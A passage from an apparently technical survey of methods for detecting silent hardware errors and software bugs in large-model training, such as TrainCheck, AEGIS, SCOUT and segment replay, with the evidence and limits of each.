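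As described earlier, Poolside uses the same idea on a larger scale. It trained a 226-billion-parameter model on 6,144 GPUs, with each replica spread over many of them. These comparisons can expose small differences, such as one described in the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*. The code that saves checkpoints had silently converted an optimizer setting to 64-bit precision on one replica while the others kept it in 32 bits, and the replicas' weights slowly drifted apart.

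The comparison needs at least two replicas. To save memory, some runs split the weights and optimizer state among all their machines, so only one copy of each value exists. Elsen and colleagues point out that comparing machines then can't detect an error in the update.

They hope that a chip that makes undetectable errors will eventually make a detectable one too. That is reasonable for a chip with a general fault, but some faults are too specific for that. Lei and colleagues traced one to a single matrix unit, while the general-purpose circuits next to it gave correct results with the same inputs. AdamW's update involves no matrix multiplication, so this chip could corrupt gradients for months without making an error that a replica comparison would catch. Poolside's optimizer, Muon, does multiply matrices in its update, so its replica comparisons might catch such a fault.

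### The BLOOM bug and rules that correct runs obey

BLOOM is an open language model with 176 billion parameters, trained in 2022 on 384 GPUs over three and a half months. For ten days, copies of some of its weights drifted apart without anyone noticing. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its main example of a silent training error.

The model was too large for one GPU, so the program split its big layers among groups of GPUs (tensor parallelism). The normalization layers, which rescale values between the big layers, were too small to be worth splitting, so every GPU in a group kept a full copy. These copies should have stayed identical, but because of a bug, the DeepSpeed training library clipped their gradients only on the first GPU of each group. Whenever clipping took effect, that GPU updated its copy differently from the others.

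The loss stayed normal, presumably because the rest of the model adapted to the slightly different copies. Merging the pieces into a single checkpoint causes trouble because the checkpoint has room for only one copy. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the bug in a small language model, where merging raised the test loss by 0.032 after 2,000 steps and by 0.047 after 4,000. A held-out loss test comparing the merged checkpoint with the live model would have caught this easily, since its threshold in the earlier example was 0.0013.

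Comparing data-parallel replicas would not have revealed the error. The same error occurred on the first GPU of each group in every replica, so corresponding GPUs still matched. Detecting it would have required comparing the GPUs within a group and knowing which of their weights should be equal.

TrainCheck, the system that Jiang and colleagues built, learns such rules automatically:

1. It records small training programs that people trust, such as official examples. The record includes function calls, settings and a hash of each weight tensor.
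2. It proposes rules from a few templates, such as "these two values are always equal" or "this function always changes that value".
3. For each rule, it compares the cases in which the rule held with those in which it failed, and looks for a condition that separates them. If it finds none, it drops the rule.
4. It checks the live run against the remaining rules.

TrainCheck can find the BLOOM rule because it searches for the conditions under which a rule holds. The proposed rule "weights are equal on different GPUs" failed 38 times for each time it held, because most weights are split across GPUs. A system that kept only rules that usually hold would have discarded it. TrainCheck learned from a run on two GPUs that the rule always holds for weights that the program has not marked as split. When the bug was reproduced, clipping first took effect in the second step, and TrainCheck raised the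 alarm in the third.

Jiang and colleagues tested TrainCheck on 20 real errors, most of them software bugs. It detected 18, each within one step of the first wrong action. Alarms based on the loss, accuracy or gradient size detected two, both in models that had stopped learning. One of TrainCheck's two misses was a bug that corrupted the saved checkpoint without affecting training. The save-and-resume comparison described earlier is designed for that kind of error.

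In the slides for their conference talk, Jiang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 2% and a slowdown of less than 11% with 100 rules. A low rate can still mean many false alarms when there are many rules. In one case, 48 of the 100 violations TrainCheck reported were false. More than half of these came from rules that expected ReLU, a function the model does not use. People could dismiss them quickly, but a system that automatically stopped training at every alarm would interrupt it unnecessarily.

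Rules of this kind do little to check arithmetic. TrainCheck can detect that two copies differ or that an optimizer step changed nothing, but a matrix product with one wrong entry breaks none of its rules.

### Sudden changes in the size of updates

The way to look for wrong arithmetic that takes the least computation is to watch summary figures such as the loss. Zheng and colleagues found that alarms on the loss and gradient size identified 25% of the defective GPUs in ByteDance's records, while the limits on the optimizer's running averages proposed by He identified 50%. In tests with artificial faults, the loss alarm caught 16% of them, on average 127 steps after the fault. These figures come from a paper about a competing system, but they fit the earlier evidence that corruption often doesn't show in the loss.

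Altenbernd and colleagues look at the weight updates instead, because a wrong gradient does harm only through them. For each group of weights $P$, they calculate the typical size of AdamW's updates $U_{t,p}$, leaving out weight decay, and take the largest result:

$$R_t = \max_P \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P} U_{t,p}^2}.$$

In a healthy run, $R_t$ changes smoothly. After an injected fault it jumped at once, while the loss rose only gradually over the following steps. The detector raises an alarm when

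$$|R_t-R_{t-1}| > \frac{\mu}{\alpha\sqrt{\Delta G_t}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average change in $R_t$ during warm-up, $\Delta G_t$ is the increase in gradient size since the previous step (zero if it fell), and $\alpha$ sets the sensitivity. It also raises an alarm whenever the gradient size is infinite or NaN.

With the paper's choice of $\alpha = 0.05$, $R_t$ has to change by 20 times the usual amount if the gradient size rises by 1, but only by twice the usual amount if it rises by 100. If the gradient size stays the same or falls, the threshold is infinite, so the formula can't detect a fault however wrong the update is.

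After an alarm, the program repeats the step. If the second result is the same, the jump was probably a normal part of training. Otherwise, the program uses the second result. Altenbernd and colleagues tried this with the bursts of faults described earlier:

| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and recomputation | Time per step without and with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
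| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 0.98 s, 0.99 s |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.93 s, 3.95 s |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 11.61 s, 11.68 s |

Recomputation restored the normal loss at all three sizes, with a slowdown of 1% or less and no false alarms in the fault-free runs. But the conditions were favorable, because the faults were in the places where they do the most damage and Altenbernd and colleagues switched them off during recomputation. A real chip might repeat the error. Zheng and colleagues found defective GPUs that failed in every replay, and recomputing on one of those would give the same wrong result. Recomputing on a different GPU would avoid this.

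Xia and colleagues later tried this kind of detector on two other models, with less success. The detector removed only about 40% of the increase in loss caused by faults that each corrupted ten values. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, it kept training from diverging but left the loss about 0.005 too high.

The formula may explain why small faults go undetected. Suppose one gradient value in a group of a million is 1,000 times too large. AdamW moves that weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate, compared with a typical 0.23 times if gradients are mostly noise. The root mean square update over the whole group rises by only about 0.01%. One such fault also has little effect on the model, but Xia and colleagues injected hundreds.

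They also measured a slowdown of 11% to 12%, probably because the detector takes about the same time in every step, however much text the step processes. Each of their GPUs processed eight sequences per step, compared with 512 for Altenbernd and colleagues, so the same delay was a much larger share of the step time. The slowdown in large production runs could fall anywhere between these extremes.

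### Why ordinary matrix checksums fail at low precision

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the work in training, and there is a classic way to check it without repeating it. If $C = AB$ and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

$$C\mathbf{1} = (AB)\mathbf{1} = A(B\mathbf{1}).$$

The left side adds up each row of the result. The right side reaches the same sums by adding up the rows of $B$ first. For example,

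$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying $A$ by these sums gives $11+2\times15 = 41$ and $3\times11+4\times15 = 93$, which match the row sums of the product $AB$. If a faulty chip returned 58 instead of 50 in the second row, that row would add up to 101 and the check would fail. For square matrices with 4,096 rows, the check adds about 0.05% to the number of arithmetic operations, though reading the data again takes extra time.

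In floating-point arithmetic, rounding makes the two sides differ slightly even on a healthy chip. In bfloat16, neighboring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so rounding one output causes an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0023. For the sum of a row of 4,096 such outputs, the standard deviation of the error is about $0.0023\times\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.14$. A hardware error of 0.1 in one output would be indistinguishable from this rounding error. Lowering the threshold enough to catch it would cause constant false alarms.

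Lei and colleagues' detector, AEGIS, avoids this problem by computing the row sums before the GPU rounds the outputs to bfloat16. This is possible because a modern GPU that multiplies bfloat16 matrices usually adds up the products in 32-bit precision (float32) and rounds only when it writes out the result. In the example, using the float32 outputs would make the noise from rounding them 65,536 times smaller, although rounding inside the long sums adds some noise back. An error that occurs after the row sums are computed, such as in writing out the rounded result, needs a different check.

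To measure the benefit, Lei and colleagues injected errors of various sizes into matrix multiplications. The table gives each size as a multiple of the usual checksum difference in float32:

| Size of the error | Detected with bfloat16 sums | Detected with float32 sums |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 98% |
| 10 | 19% | 100% |
| 100 | 62% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 84% | 100% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% |

In production, checksums from bfloat16 outputs never led them to a faulty GPU.

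Attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, allows an even cheaper check. For each token, attention assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and these weights add up to 1. Let $P$ be the table of attention weights, with one row per token, and $dO$ the gradient that arrives at the attention output. The backward pass calculates $dV = P^\top dO$. Adding up the rows of $dV$ gives

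$$\mathbf{1}^\top dV = \mathbf{1}^\top P^\top dO = (P\mathbf{1})^\top dO = \mathbf{1}^\top dO,$$

because $P\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The program therefore only needs to compare the column sums of two matrices that it has anyway. Many errors in calculating the attention weights also break this equality, because the weights then no longer add up to 1. If the inputs to attention are already wrong, however, the weights still add up to 1 and the check passes.

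### How AEGIS confirms a suspicion

In AEGIS, a checksum difference suggests corruption but doesn't prove it. Confirming it requires repeating the calculation exactly, which would slow training too much if done for every operation. AEGIS therefore compares only checksums at first and saves just enough data to repeat a suspicious calculation later. GPUs in a large run regularly sit idle while waiting for results from one another, and AEGIS uses these pauses to repeat the calculation and compare the results bit by bit. Because ByteDance's training is deterministic, AEGIS can count a mismatch, and only a mismatch, as corruption.

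For a typical matrix multiplication, AEGIS repeats only the row with the largest checksum difference. It saves that row of $A$ and of the result, and the weights in $B$ are usually still in memory. The threshold for suspicion doubles after a suspicious result and falls again after a while without one, so a noisy phase of training doesn't create more work than fits in the idle time.

AEGIS also checks calculations that training already repeats. To save memory, many programs discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. On a healthy chip, the two versions are identical. AEGIS reduces each to a short fingerprint and compares the fingerprints, with no tolerance for rounding. It needs a fingerprint only at the end of each repeated chain of operations, since an error earlier in the chain normally changes the final result too. Elsen and colleagues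 suggested this comparison in 2023, but noted that programs were moving away from recalculation because it takes time. If a run doesn't recalculate these results, detection depends more on the checksums.

AEGIS found the 18 incidents mentioned earlier, on 13 faulty GPUs, during 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss, so alarms for NaN and infinite values would have missed most of them. The slowdown was only 0.86% because AEGIS ran the checksums on a sample of operations. Running them on every matrix multiplication slowed test runs by about 2.4% on average.

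Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the decline to removing faulty GPUs, which is plausible because every fault they found recurred on the same device.

The fingerprints accounted for 12 incidents, and the checksums and related warnings for the other six. This doesn't mean that fingerprints are twice as good, because they covered more kinds of operations and AEGIS used the checksums only on a sample. Both are necessary. Lei and colleagues ran training jobs on eight GPUs with known faults, ten times each. AEGIS detected all eight, but no single check did. The manufacturer's own diagnostic test, which takes hours, detected two. (It would probably do better on a random sample of faulty GPUs, because these eight had already passed offline tests before they joined the cluster.)

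One of the 18 incidents counts against the common view that memory is safe. A single bit of a stored 32-bit number changed between the forward and backward passes. Error-correcting memory should have repaired the error but neither repaired nor reported it.

Lei and colleagues also repeated whole training jobs and investigated unexplained crashes to look for incidents that AEGIS had missed. They found one, an error in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. Rare errors could easily have escaped both AEGIS and the search, so detecting 18 of the 19 known incidents does not establish a 95% detection rate. Still, no other check in this section has comparable evidence from production.

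For errors too small to trigger a recalculation, AEGIS compares checksum differences across replicas and warns when one replica's value differs from the others by a large factor, such as a million. Of 21 such warnings, 11 came from GPUs that turned out to be faulty. Six came from a single GPU whose fault the offline tests could not reproduce, and three came from different GPUs during warm-up, when unusual values are common.

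### Which calculations need the most protection?

Checking everything takes time, so it helps to know where errors do lasting harm. Xia and colleagues investigated this in August 2026 by corrupting the output of one component at a time in two small language models. They compared each damaged run with fault-free runs when it deviated most and again at the end.

In the forward pass, corrupting the layers that process each token separately caused large jumps in the loss, which then faded. Errors in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but did the most lasting damage. Attention compares these two sets of values to decide which tokens are relevant to each other. It converts the resulting scores into weights between 0 and 1, so a huge error in a score can't produce a huge output. But it can make the model attend to the wrong tokens, and the model then learns from that.

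Altenbernd and colleagues had found that forward errors generally don't last beyond the batch in which they occur, even when attention scores reached $3\times10^{20}$. The two results are compatible because Xia and colleagues corrupted 100,000 values at a time and their fault-free runs ended within 0.0005 of each other. They could therefore see effects that would have been lost in the 0.006 variation between Altenbernd and colleagues' runs.

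In the backward pass, the location made much less difference, and the size of the gradients mattered more. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, and flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. For example, a gradient of $2^{-20}$, or about 0.000001, has an exponent field of 107 in bfloat16, or 01101011 in binary. Flipping the fourth bit from the left makes the gradient 65,536 times larger. If the program first multiplies the gradient by $2^{15}$, the field becomes 122, or 01111010. Flipping the same bit then makes the gradient 65,536 times smaller, which does little harm.

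TrainSDC, the resulting system, multiplies the loss by $2^{15}$ before the backward pass, which scales up every gradient, and divides the gradients by the same factor before the update, so the update is unchanged when there is no fault. In the forward pass, TrainSDC calculates all queries and keys twice and compares their fingerprints. For the other components, it measures how much each one changes the overall size of the signal and looks for a GPU that differs from the rest. If either forward check fails, the program repeats the step.

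Xia and colleagues tested these measures separately on models with 1 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. With ten corrupted values per fault, the final loss exceeded that of a fault-free run by the following amounts:

| Protection | Llama 3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0172 | 0.0230 |
| Queries and keys only | 0.0169 | 0.0215 |
| Signal size only | 0.0144 | 0.0198 |
| Gradient scaling only | 0.0003 | 0.0011 |
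| All three | −0.00004 | 0.000004 |

Gradient scaling alone removed at least 95% of the damage, while checking only the queries and keys achieved very little. So for small faults, the gradients need protection most, as Altenbernd and colleagues also found. When each fault corrupted 100,000 values, scaling alone did not prevent infinite values. All three measures together kept the loss within 0.0007 of normal where unprotected training diverged, and slowed training by 1.7% on the Llama model and 6.8% on the Qwen model.

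TrainSDC achieved this even though it caught only about 42% of all forward faults with ten corrupted values and 82% of those with 100,000. It caught every error in the queries and keys, and raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. The final loss was almost normal, so the faults it missed must have been mostly harmless.

These experiments assume that a fault does not produce the same error twice, since Xia and colleagues injected no faults into the second calculation or the repeated step. On a GPU that makes the same error every time, both sets of queries and keys would be wrong in the same way, and their fingerprints would match. The fingerprints in AEGIS have the same weakness when both calculations run on one chip. Detecting such a fault requires repeating the calculation on another machine.

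## When does re-running recorded training show that a checkpoint is sound?

If a training team has kept an earlier checkpoint and the batches that followed it, the team can repeat that stretch of training on another machine and check whether the result matches the next checkpoint. This test, called segment replay, covers every part of the training state that affects the result and doesn't require an estimate of what the loss should be. The one-step resume test described earlier is its shortest form.

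Replaying a segment takes three steps:

1. Load the complete training state from the start of the segment, including the optimizer moments and the random-number state.
2. Train on the recorded batches in their original order, with the original code and settings, up to the step at which the run saved its next checkpoint.
3. Compare the replayed weights $\hat W_i$ with the saved weights $W_i$, and do the same for the moments.

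*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a protocol for proving that somebody trained a model. The trainer logs the weights every $k$ steps, the examples used in each step, signatures of the data and the training settings. A verifier then re-runs any steps it chooses. Jia and colleagues also wanted to catch workers whose results are wrong because of a hardware failure, but most of the later research concerns fraud. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that a cheat can forge a log that passes, using a fraction of the computation that earlier forgeries needed. According to *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), nobody had fixed this weakness three years later. Accidental damage doesn't involve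 forged logs, so what matters there is how closely the replay has to match and how much of the run the team replays.

### How close is close enough?

On a deterministic system, the replayed state should equal the saved one bit for bit. If even one bit differs, either the original run or the replay made an error.

Most systems are not deterministic, so an honest replay lands near the saved weights but not exactly on them. The verifier accepts the segment if the distance between the two is below a tolerance $\delta$. To give that distance a scale, Jia and colleagues divide the largest replay error by a reference distance:

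$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert = \frac{\max_i \lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{d_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $d_{\text{ref}}$ is how far apart two complete runs of the same recipe end up when their random choices differ. A normalized error of 0.01 means the worst replay missed by 1% of that distance.

Choi and colleagues compare the error with how far the weights moved during the segment:

$$e_i = \frac{\lVert \hat W_i - W_i\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1}\rVert\right)}.$$

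This value is 0 for a perfect match and reaches its maximum of 2 if the saved checkpoint is a copy of the previous one, as in the duplicated Pythia files.

Suppose the weights move by 100 during a segment and the tolerance is 0.05. An error of length 5 then passes. In the earlier worked example, an error of length 0.016 in a steep direction failed a held-out loss test, so an error about 300 times as long could pass this replay. A bit flip that changes one weight from 0.02 to 0.32 would produce an $e_i$ of 0.003, well within the tolerance.

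*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) notes that a distance reduces all the weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall within the tolerance. Computing the held-out loss of both end states on the same batch is a sensible precaution, because it takes little time and can expose a harmful error that changes the weights only slightly.

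The tolerance has to exceed the ordinary noise of a replay but stay far below $d_{\text{ref}}$. Fang and colleagues argue that nobody understands how this noise spreads through training well enough to choose the best value. The noise also limits how long a segment can be, because training can amplify small differences. Shorter segments allow a stricter tolerance but require more checkpoints.

### How many segments to replay

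Replaying the whole run takes about as much computing as the run itself. (It need not take as long, because each segment starts from a saved state and many machines can work on different segments at once.) Most proposals therefore replay a random sample. If a fraction $f$ of a large number of segments is bad, the earlier formula for repeated tests of a chip applies again, and $k$ random replays include at least one bad segment with probability

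$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

| Share of bad segments | Found with 20 replays | Found with 100 replays | Replays needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 18% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 2,995 |

These figures assume that replaying a bad segment always shows that it is bad. If a run has 1,000 segments and one is bad, the chance of including it in 20 replays is again 2%, and a 95% chance requires replaying 950 segments.

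Twenty clean replays are weak evidence that a checkpoint is sound. Even if 14% of the segments were bad, a random sample of 20 would miss all the bad ones about one time in 20.

Replaying is much more efficient when it targets suspicious stretches. In Google's figures for Gemini 2.5, cited earlier, one in 17 steps re-run on suspicion was corrupted, compared with about one in 6,700 steps overall. Memorization tests take less compute than replaying and can serve as a first screen for segments where the run appears to have skipped some data.

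Jia and colleagues suggest replaying the training steps with the largest weight changes, because a forged log tends to contain jumps. This is less useful for finding chip faults, since AdamW limits how far one wrong gradient can move a weight. A team looking for accidental damage should replay a random sample of steps as well as those its alarms flag.

### Where to start, and on which machine

Suppose a run has ten segments and a chip error damages the weights during the fourth. Replaying segment 4 reveals a mismatch, but replaying segments 5 to 10 does not, because each of those replays starts from a saved state that already contains the damage. Someone who replayed only the last segment would accept the damaged checkpoint 10.

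A matching replay shows that a checkpoint follows correctly from the state before it. To conclude that the checkpoint is sound, a team also needs a starting state that it already trusts and a matching replay of every segment between that state and the checkpoint. The initial weights are a natural starting point because the team can regenerate them from the recorded random seed. Once the first segment passes, its end state becomes the trusted start of the next. The team should store a checksum with each accepted state.

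The replay should run on a different device, because some defective GPUs repeat their errors exactly. For a bitwise comparison, the second device should normally be another unit of the same chip model, because other models may round differently. If the results differ, a replay on a third device can help show which result was wrong.

Re-running training on a different device doesn't help detect software bugs. With the transposed expert matrices in gpt-oss-20b, the replay would match the recorded run exactly because it would use the same wrong matrices.

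### SCOUT: asking the replicas to repeat each other's work

Replaying whole segments requires spare machines. SCOUT, which Wang released in August 2026, instead uses the replicas that a large run already has. It finds workers (usually one GPU each) that should produce the same result from the same calculation, and checks whether they do.

Two workers are equivalent if they handle the same part of the model in different replicas. For example, eight GPUs might hold four replicas, each split across two GPUs. Workers 0, 2, 4 and 6 then form one group, and workers 1, 3, 5 and 7 form the other. Between training steps, SCOUT tests a group as follows:

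1. One worker sends the others an input that it recorded for a sampled layer, along with its random-number state. SCOUT checks that everyone received the same values.
2. Every worker runs the layer forward and backward on copies, using deterministic kernels. The live training state doesn't change, and training itself need not be deterministic.
3. Each worker reduces its outputs and gradients to 64-bit signatures and shares them.
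4. If more than half of the workers agree, SCOUT flags those that differ. Without such a majority, it reports a disagreement but names no culprit.

A group of two can therefore detect an error but can't tell which worker made it.

SCOUT also tests the optimizer when each replica holds a full copy of the optimizer state. Before a real update, it copies a slice of 64,000 weights with their gradients and moments. It then repeats the update on the copy and compares the results across workers. The slice changes from test to test.

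Because some chips fail only on numbers of a certain size, SCOUT can also run the layer on its input multiplied by 0.1 and by 10. If a model has $N$ similar layers and SCOUT tests $V$ versions of the input every $I$ steps, the extra work is roughly

$$\frac{V}{I\,N}$$

of the training time. With three versions, a test every 20 steps and 50 layers, that is 0.3%. This is a calculation and not a measurement, and it leaves out the time for exchanging inputs and signatures.

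The test runs on the live machines, with the memory use and heat of the real job. A fault that depends on those conditions is more likely to appear there than in a test on an idle machine.

SCOUT, however, compares the workers' answers to a fresh calculation rather than repeating old training steps, so it can miss a fault that occurred only once. Replaying the recorded segment would catch that fault if the sample included that segment. Agreement also doesn't prove that the weights are right, because replicas that have averaged in a wrong gradient still match, as in the earlier checksum comparisons.

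### Why one clean cycle is not enough

SCOUT uses its tests to decide which checkpoints are safe to restart from. In an ordinary model, every token passes through the same layers and the matrices always have the same size, so one clean test certifies the checkpoint saved after it.

Mixture-of-experts models are harder to check because the number of tokens that reach an expert varies from step to step. The GPU may divide the work differently for 128 tokens than for 512, and a fault may affect only one of these cases. Testing every possible token count during training would take too long.

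SCOUT shortens the list of sizes to test before training starts. It records how often each size uses each sequence of operations on the chip. Suppose one size uses sequence A 10 times and sequence B once, and another uses A 6 times and B once. If both sizes run with the same kernel settings, testing the first also covers the second. For one expert layer, this reduced the list from 3,457 sizes to 16.

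During training, SCOUT tests one size at a time and completes a cycle when it has tested the whole list. At the end of a clean cycle, SCOUT saves the current state as a candidate and certifies it as a checkpoint only if the next cycle is also clean.

The second cycle can catch a fault that starts after the first cycle has already tested the affected size. With 16 sizes and a test every 20 steps, a cycle takes 320 steps. Suppose the third test passes at step 60, and at step 70 a GPU develops a fault that affects only the size in that test. The remaining 13 tests pass, so the first cycle finds no fault, but the checkpoint saved at step 320 contains up to 250 steps of damage. The third test runs again at step 380 and exposes the fault before SCOUT certifies that checkpoint. The run can then return to the checkpoint from before the first cycle.

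The newest certified checkpoint is always between one and two cycles old, so recovering from a confirmed error in this example means repeating 320 to 640 steps. After other failures, SCOUT can often avoid going back this far. If all machines are still reachable, it runs the full list of tests at once and, if they pass, uses the newest checkpoint. SCOUT doesn't treat a worker's slowness alone as evidence of corruption.

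The second cycle still relies on the fault recurring. If the fault corrupts a few steps and then disappears before its test, SCOUT certifies a damaged checkpoint.

### How well has SCOUT worked?

Wang injected 344 numerical faults, 64 of them nearly invisible, into ordinary models, and SCOUT identified the faulty worker every time. It raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults. In three recovery tests that divided the model among GPUs in different ways, SCOUT rejected the damaged checkpoint and restored the previous state bit for bit. In a mixture-of-experts model, it found a worker with corrupted expert weights at both sizes tested.

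The perfect score is good evidence that the comparison works, but weaker evidence that it would catch real hardware faults. Software injected all of the faults, and the main tests trained a small three-layer model on 16 GPUs in two host machines. Seeing no false alarms in thirty clean runs is also compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 10% per run, although exact comparisons of deterministic results should rarely raise false alarms. Wang did not measure the slowdown in full-scale training. AEGIS, by contrast, has found faulty GPUs in production.

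Some runs also lack the copies that SCOUT needs, because they split their weights and optimizer state among all workers. SCOUT can still gather one layer's weights and have every worker run that layer, but it has no second copy of a stored piece to compare. It therefore skips that comparison and the optimizer test, so damage to a stored optimizer moment would go unnoticed.

### OVIG: comparing gradients at the end of a segment

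Three other systems from 2026 check the recorded training steps. They were designed for use on someone else's training, but a team could keep the same records for its own runs.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider a customer who pays an outside company to fine-tune a model. The company saves the trained weights and any optimizer state every $s$ steps and publishes a hash that commits it to these records. The system chooses random intervals only after the hash is published, and a committee re-runs them on its own GPUs.

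OVIG compares gradients rather than measuring the distance between the weights. The committee computes the gradient on one batch twice, at the replayed weights $\hat W$ and at the saved weights $W$, and takes the difference for each weight. The median difference, the largest difference and a range of percentiles in between must each stay below a limit.

The expansion used earlier for the loss helps to explain why gradients are useful. For a small error,

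$$\nabla L(\hat W)-\nabla L(W) \approx H(\hat W-W),$$

where $H$ is the curvature matrix. An error of length 0.01 changes the gradient by 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10, but by only 0.00001 in a direction with curvature 0.001. The gradient comparison therefore responds mainly to errors that can affect the loss on that batch, while a plain distance counts both errors equally. Su and colleagues give different reasons for their choice. Operations such as clipping can shrink an error before it reaches the weights, and a single distance can hide an error concentrated in a few places.

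They set the limits by repeating honest training on ten GPU models from NVIDIA and AMD, then tripling the largest differences. Even before tripling, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. After tripling, limits calibrated on one dataset rejected 1.1% of honest intervals on another.

In tests with four kinds of incorrect training, OVIG flagged every altered interval that it replayed. The changes included leaving out a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient and calculating in lower precision than declared. These resemble software faults, which suggests that OVIG could also catch accidental damage.

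Su and colleagues also planted small manipulations designed to stay just within each method's limits. In Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, a tolerance on weight distance stopped all of them when each replay covered one step, but 13% succeeded at 100 steps and all succeeded at 2,000. None succeeded against OVIG at any length. This supports the concern that a distance tolerance becomes too loose over long segments.

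OVIG added 14.3% to the computation in a modeled million-step run when it used 2,000-step intervals and replayed 5% of them. That seems low for a committee of five, since five members each repeating 5% of the steps should add about 25%, unless a replayed step takes less computation than an original one. The experiment also trained only 25 million of the model's weights, with an optimizer that keeps no moments, so records of a full AdamW run would be much larger.

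The company in this example saves 500 intervals, of which the committee replays 25. A single bad interval therefore has a 95% chance of going unchecked. OVIG's perfect detection rate applies only to the intervals that the committee replays. Su and colleagues also exclude attacks on the optimizer state from their claims.

### Training Witnesses: a record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a program that records far less than a checkpoint at every update. It multiplies each weight matrix $\theta$ by a fixed, narrower matrix $Q$ and hashes the result, which takes much less time than copying all the weights. It also hashes the optimizer state and the batch.

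Changing one weight almost always changes the sketch. An error goes undetected only if it is so small that rounding removes it, or if it changes many weights and the effects cancel in the multiplication. Random damage is very unlikely to cancel this way.

The program records the states before and after an update, then decides at random whether to replay it. It replays about 1% of updates and compares the replay's sketch, whole optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight with the original results.

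The two parts of the record cover different errors. The sketch after one update must match the sketch before the next, so the program can detect if somebody swaps the weights between any two updates in the run. But if a chip calculates an update wrongly, the program records the wrong result and continues from it. Only replaying that update can reveal the error, and each update has a 1% chance of being replayed. A fault that spoils 300 updates has a 95% chance of being discovered.

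The verifier also needs the full initial training state. Liu and Sharma prove their guarantee step by step from that state, so an error in it would undermine the guarantee for every later step.

For a 2-billion-parameter model on two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These conditions were favorable because the GPUs could copy data while waiting for each other. In tests on a 100-million-parameter model, the system detected random changes to the weights almost every time. It detected altered training data about as often as the sampling formula predicts.

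The replay runs on the training hardware, so it would miss chip errors that repeat exactly. The system also relies on a protected program that a dishonest trainer must not be able to alter or imitate. This requirement matters less to a team checking its own machines.

### SciCheck: ten random segments

*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) stays closest to the original protocol. For every 50-step segment, a scientist saves the full state at the start, the order of the batches and the weights at the end. A second scientist re-runs ten random segments and divides each error by the distance the replayed weights moved.

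The second scientist also trains a reference model and uses it to judge whether the submitted run's gradient statistics look normal. This caught some kinds of tampering but not skipped training. In the simulated frauds, the cheat replaced the missing statistics with slightly altered ones from real training steps, and no statistical method could tell these runs from genuine ones much better than chance.

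Replay did catch partly fabricated runs, roughly as often as the sampling allowed. SciCheck accepted 31% to 47% of runs that were 10% fabricated, depending on the type of model. The formula predicts that up to 35% of such runs will pass with ten replays. SciCheck accepted 2% to 4% of runs that were 30% fabricated and none that were 50% fabricated.

One of the misses had a different cause: the tolerance was too loose. To set the tolerance, the second scientist re-runs segments of the reference model and multiplies the largest error by ten. For the image classifier, whose calculations were not exactly repeatable, this produced tolerances of up to 0.84, so a segment could miss its target by 84% of the distance it had traveled and still pass. In the missed case, training had run for only 35 of the 50 steps, but the error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65.

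Re-running the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds for these tiny models (at most 500,000 parameters). But the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mainly because of the reference run. Since replay accounted for most of the detection, a team could leave out the reference model and calibrate the tolerance on a few segments it trusts.

SciCheck also doesn't verify that each segment starts where the previous one ended, or that the last one ends at the submitted model. Nguyen and colleagues note that comparing the stored hashes would fix this. OVIG avoids the problem by using the same saved state as the end of one interval and the start of the next.

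| | OVIG | Training Witnesses | SciCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it records | Trained weights and optimizer state every 2,000 steps | Weight sketch and hashes of optimizer state and batch at every update | Full starting state, batch order and final weights of every 50-step segment |
| What it replays | 5% of intervals, on other GPUs | About 1% of updates, on the training hardware | Ten segments per run |
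| What it compares | Gradients, within calibrated limits | Sketch, optimizer state and one weight | Weight distance relative to movement |
| Reported cost | 14.3% more computing | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining |
| Chance of replaying one given bad stretch | 5% | 1% | 1.5% to 12% |
| Reported misses | None in replayed intervals | Altered data in updates that it didn't replay | 31% to 47% of runs with 10% fabricated |

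The overheads were measured on very different models and hardware, so they can't be used to rank the systems. For recovery, the chance that an audit replays a particular bad stretch matters more. A random audit can show that a run was mostly computed correctly, but a team that wants to restart from a particular checkpoint needs to know whether the steps leading to it were correct. If the last accepted state is 5,000 steps before that checkpoint and the run saves every 1,000 steps, the team has five segments to replay. With enough spare machines, it can replay all five at once in about the time it takes to replay one.

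## Can trusted data expose deliberate tampering?

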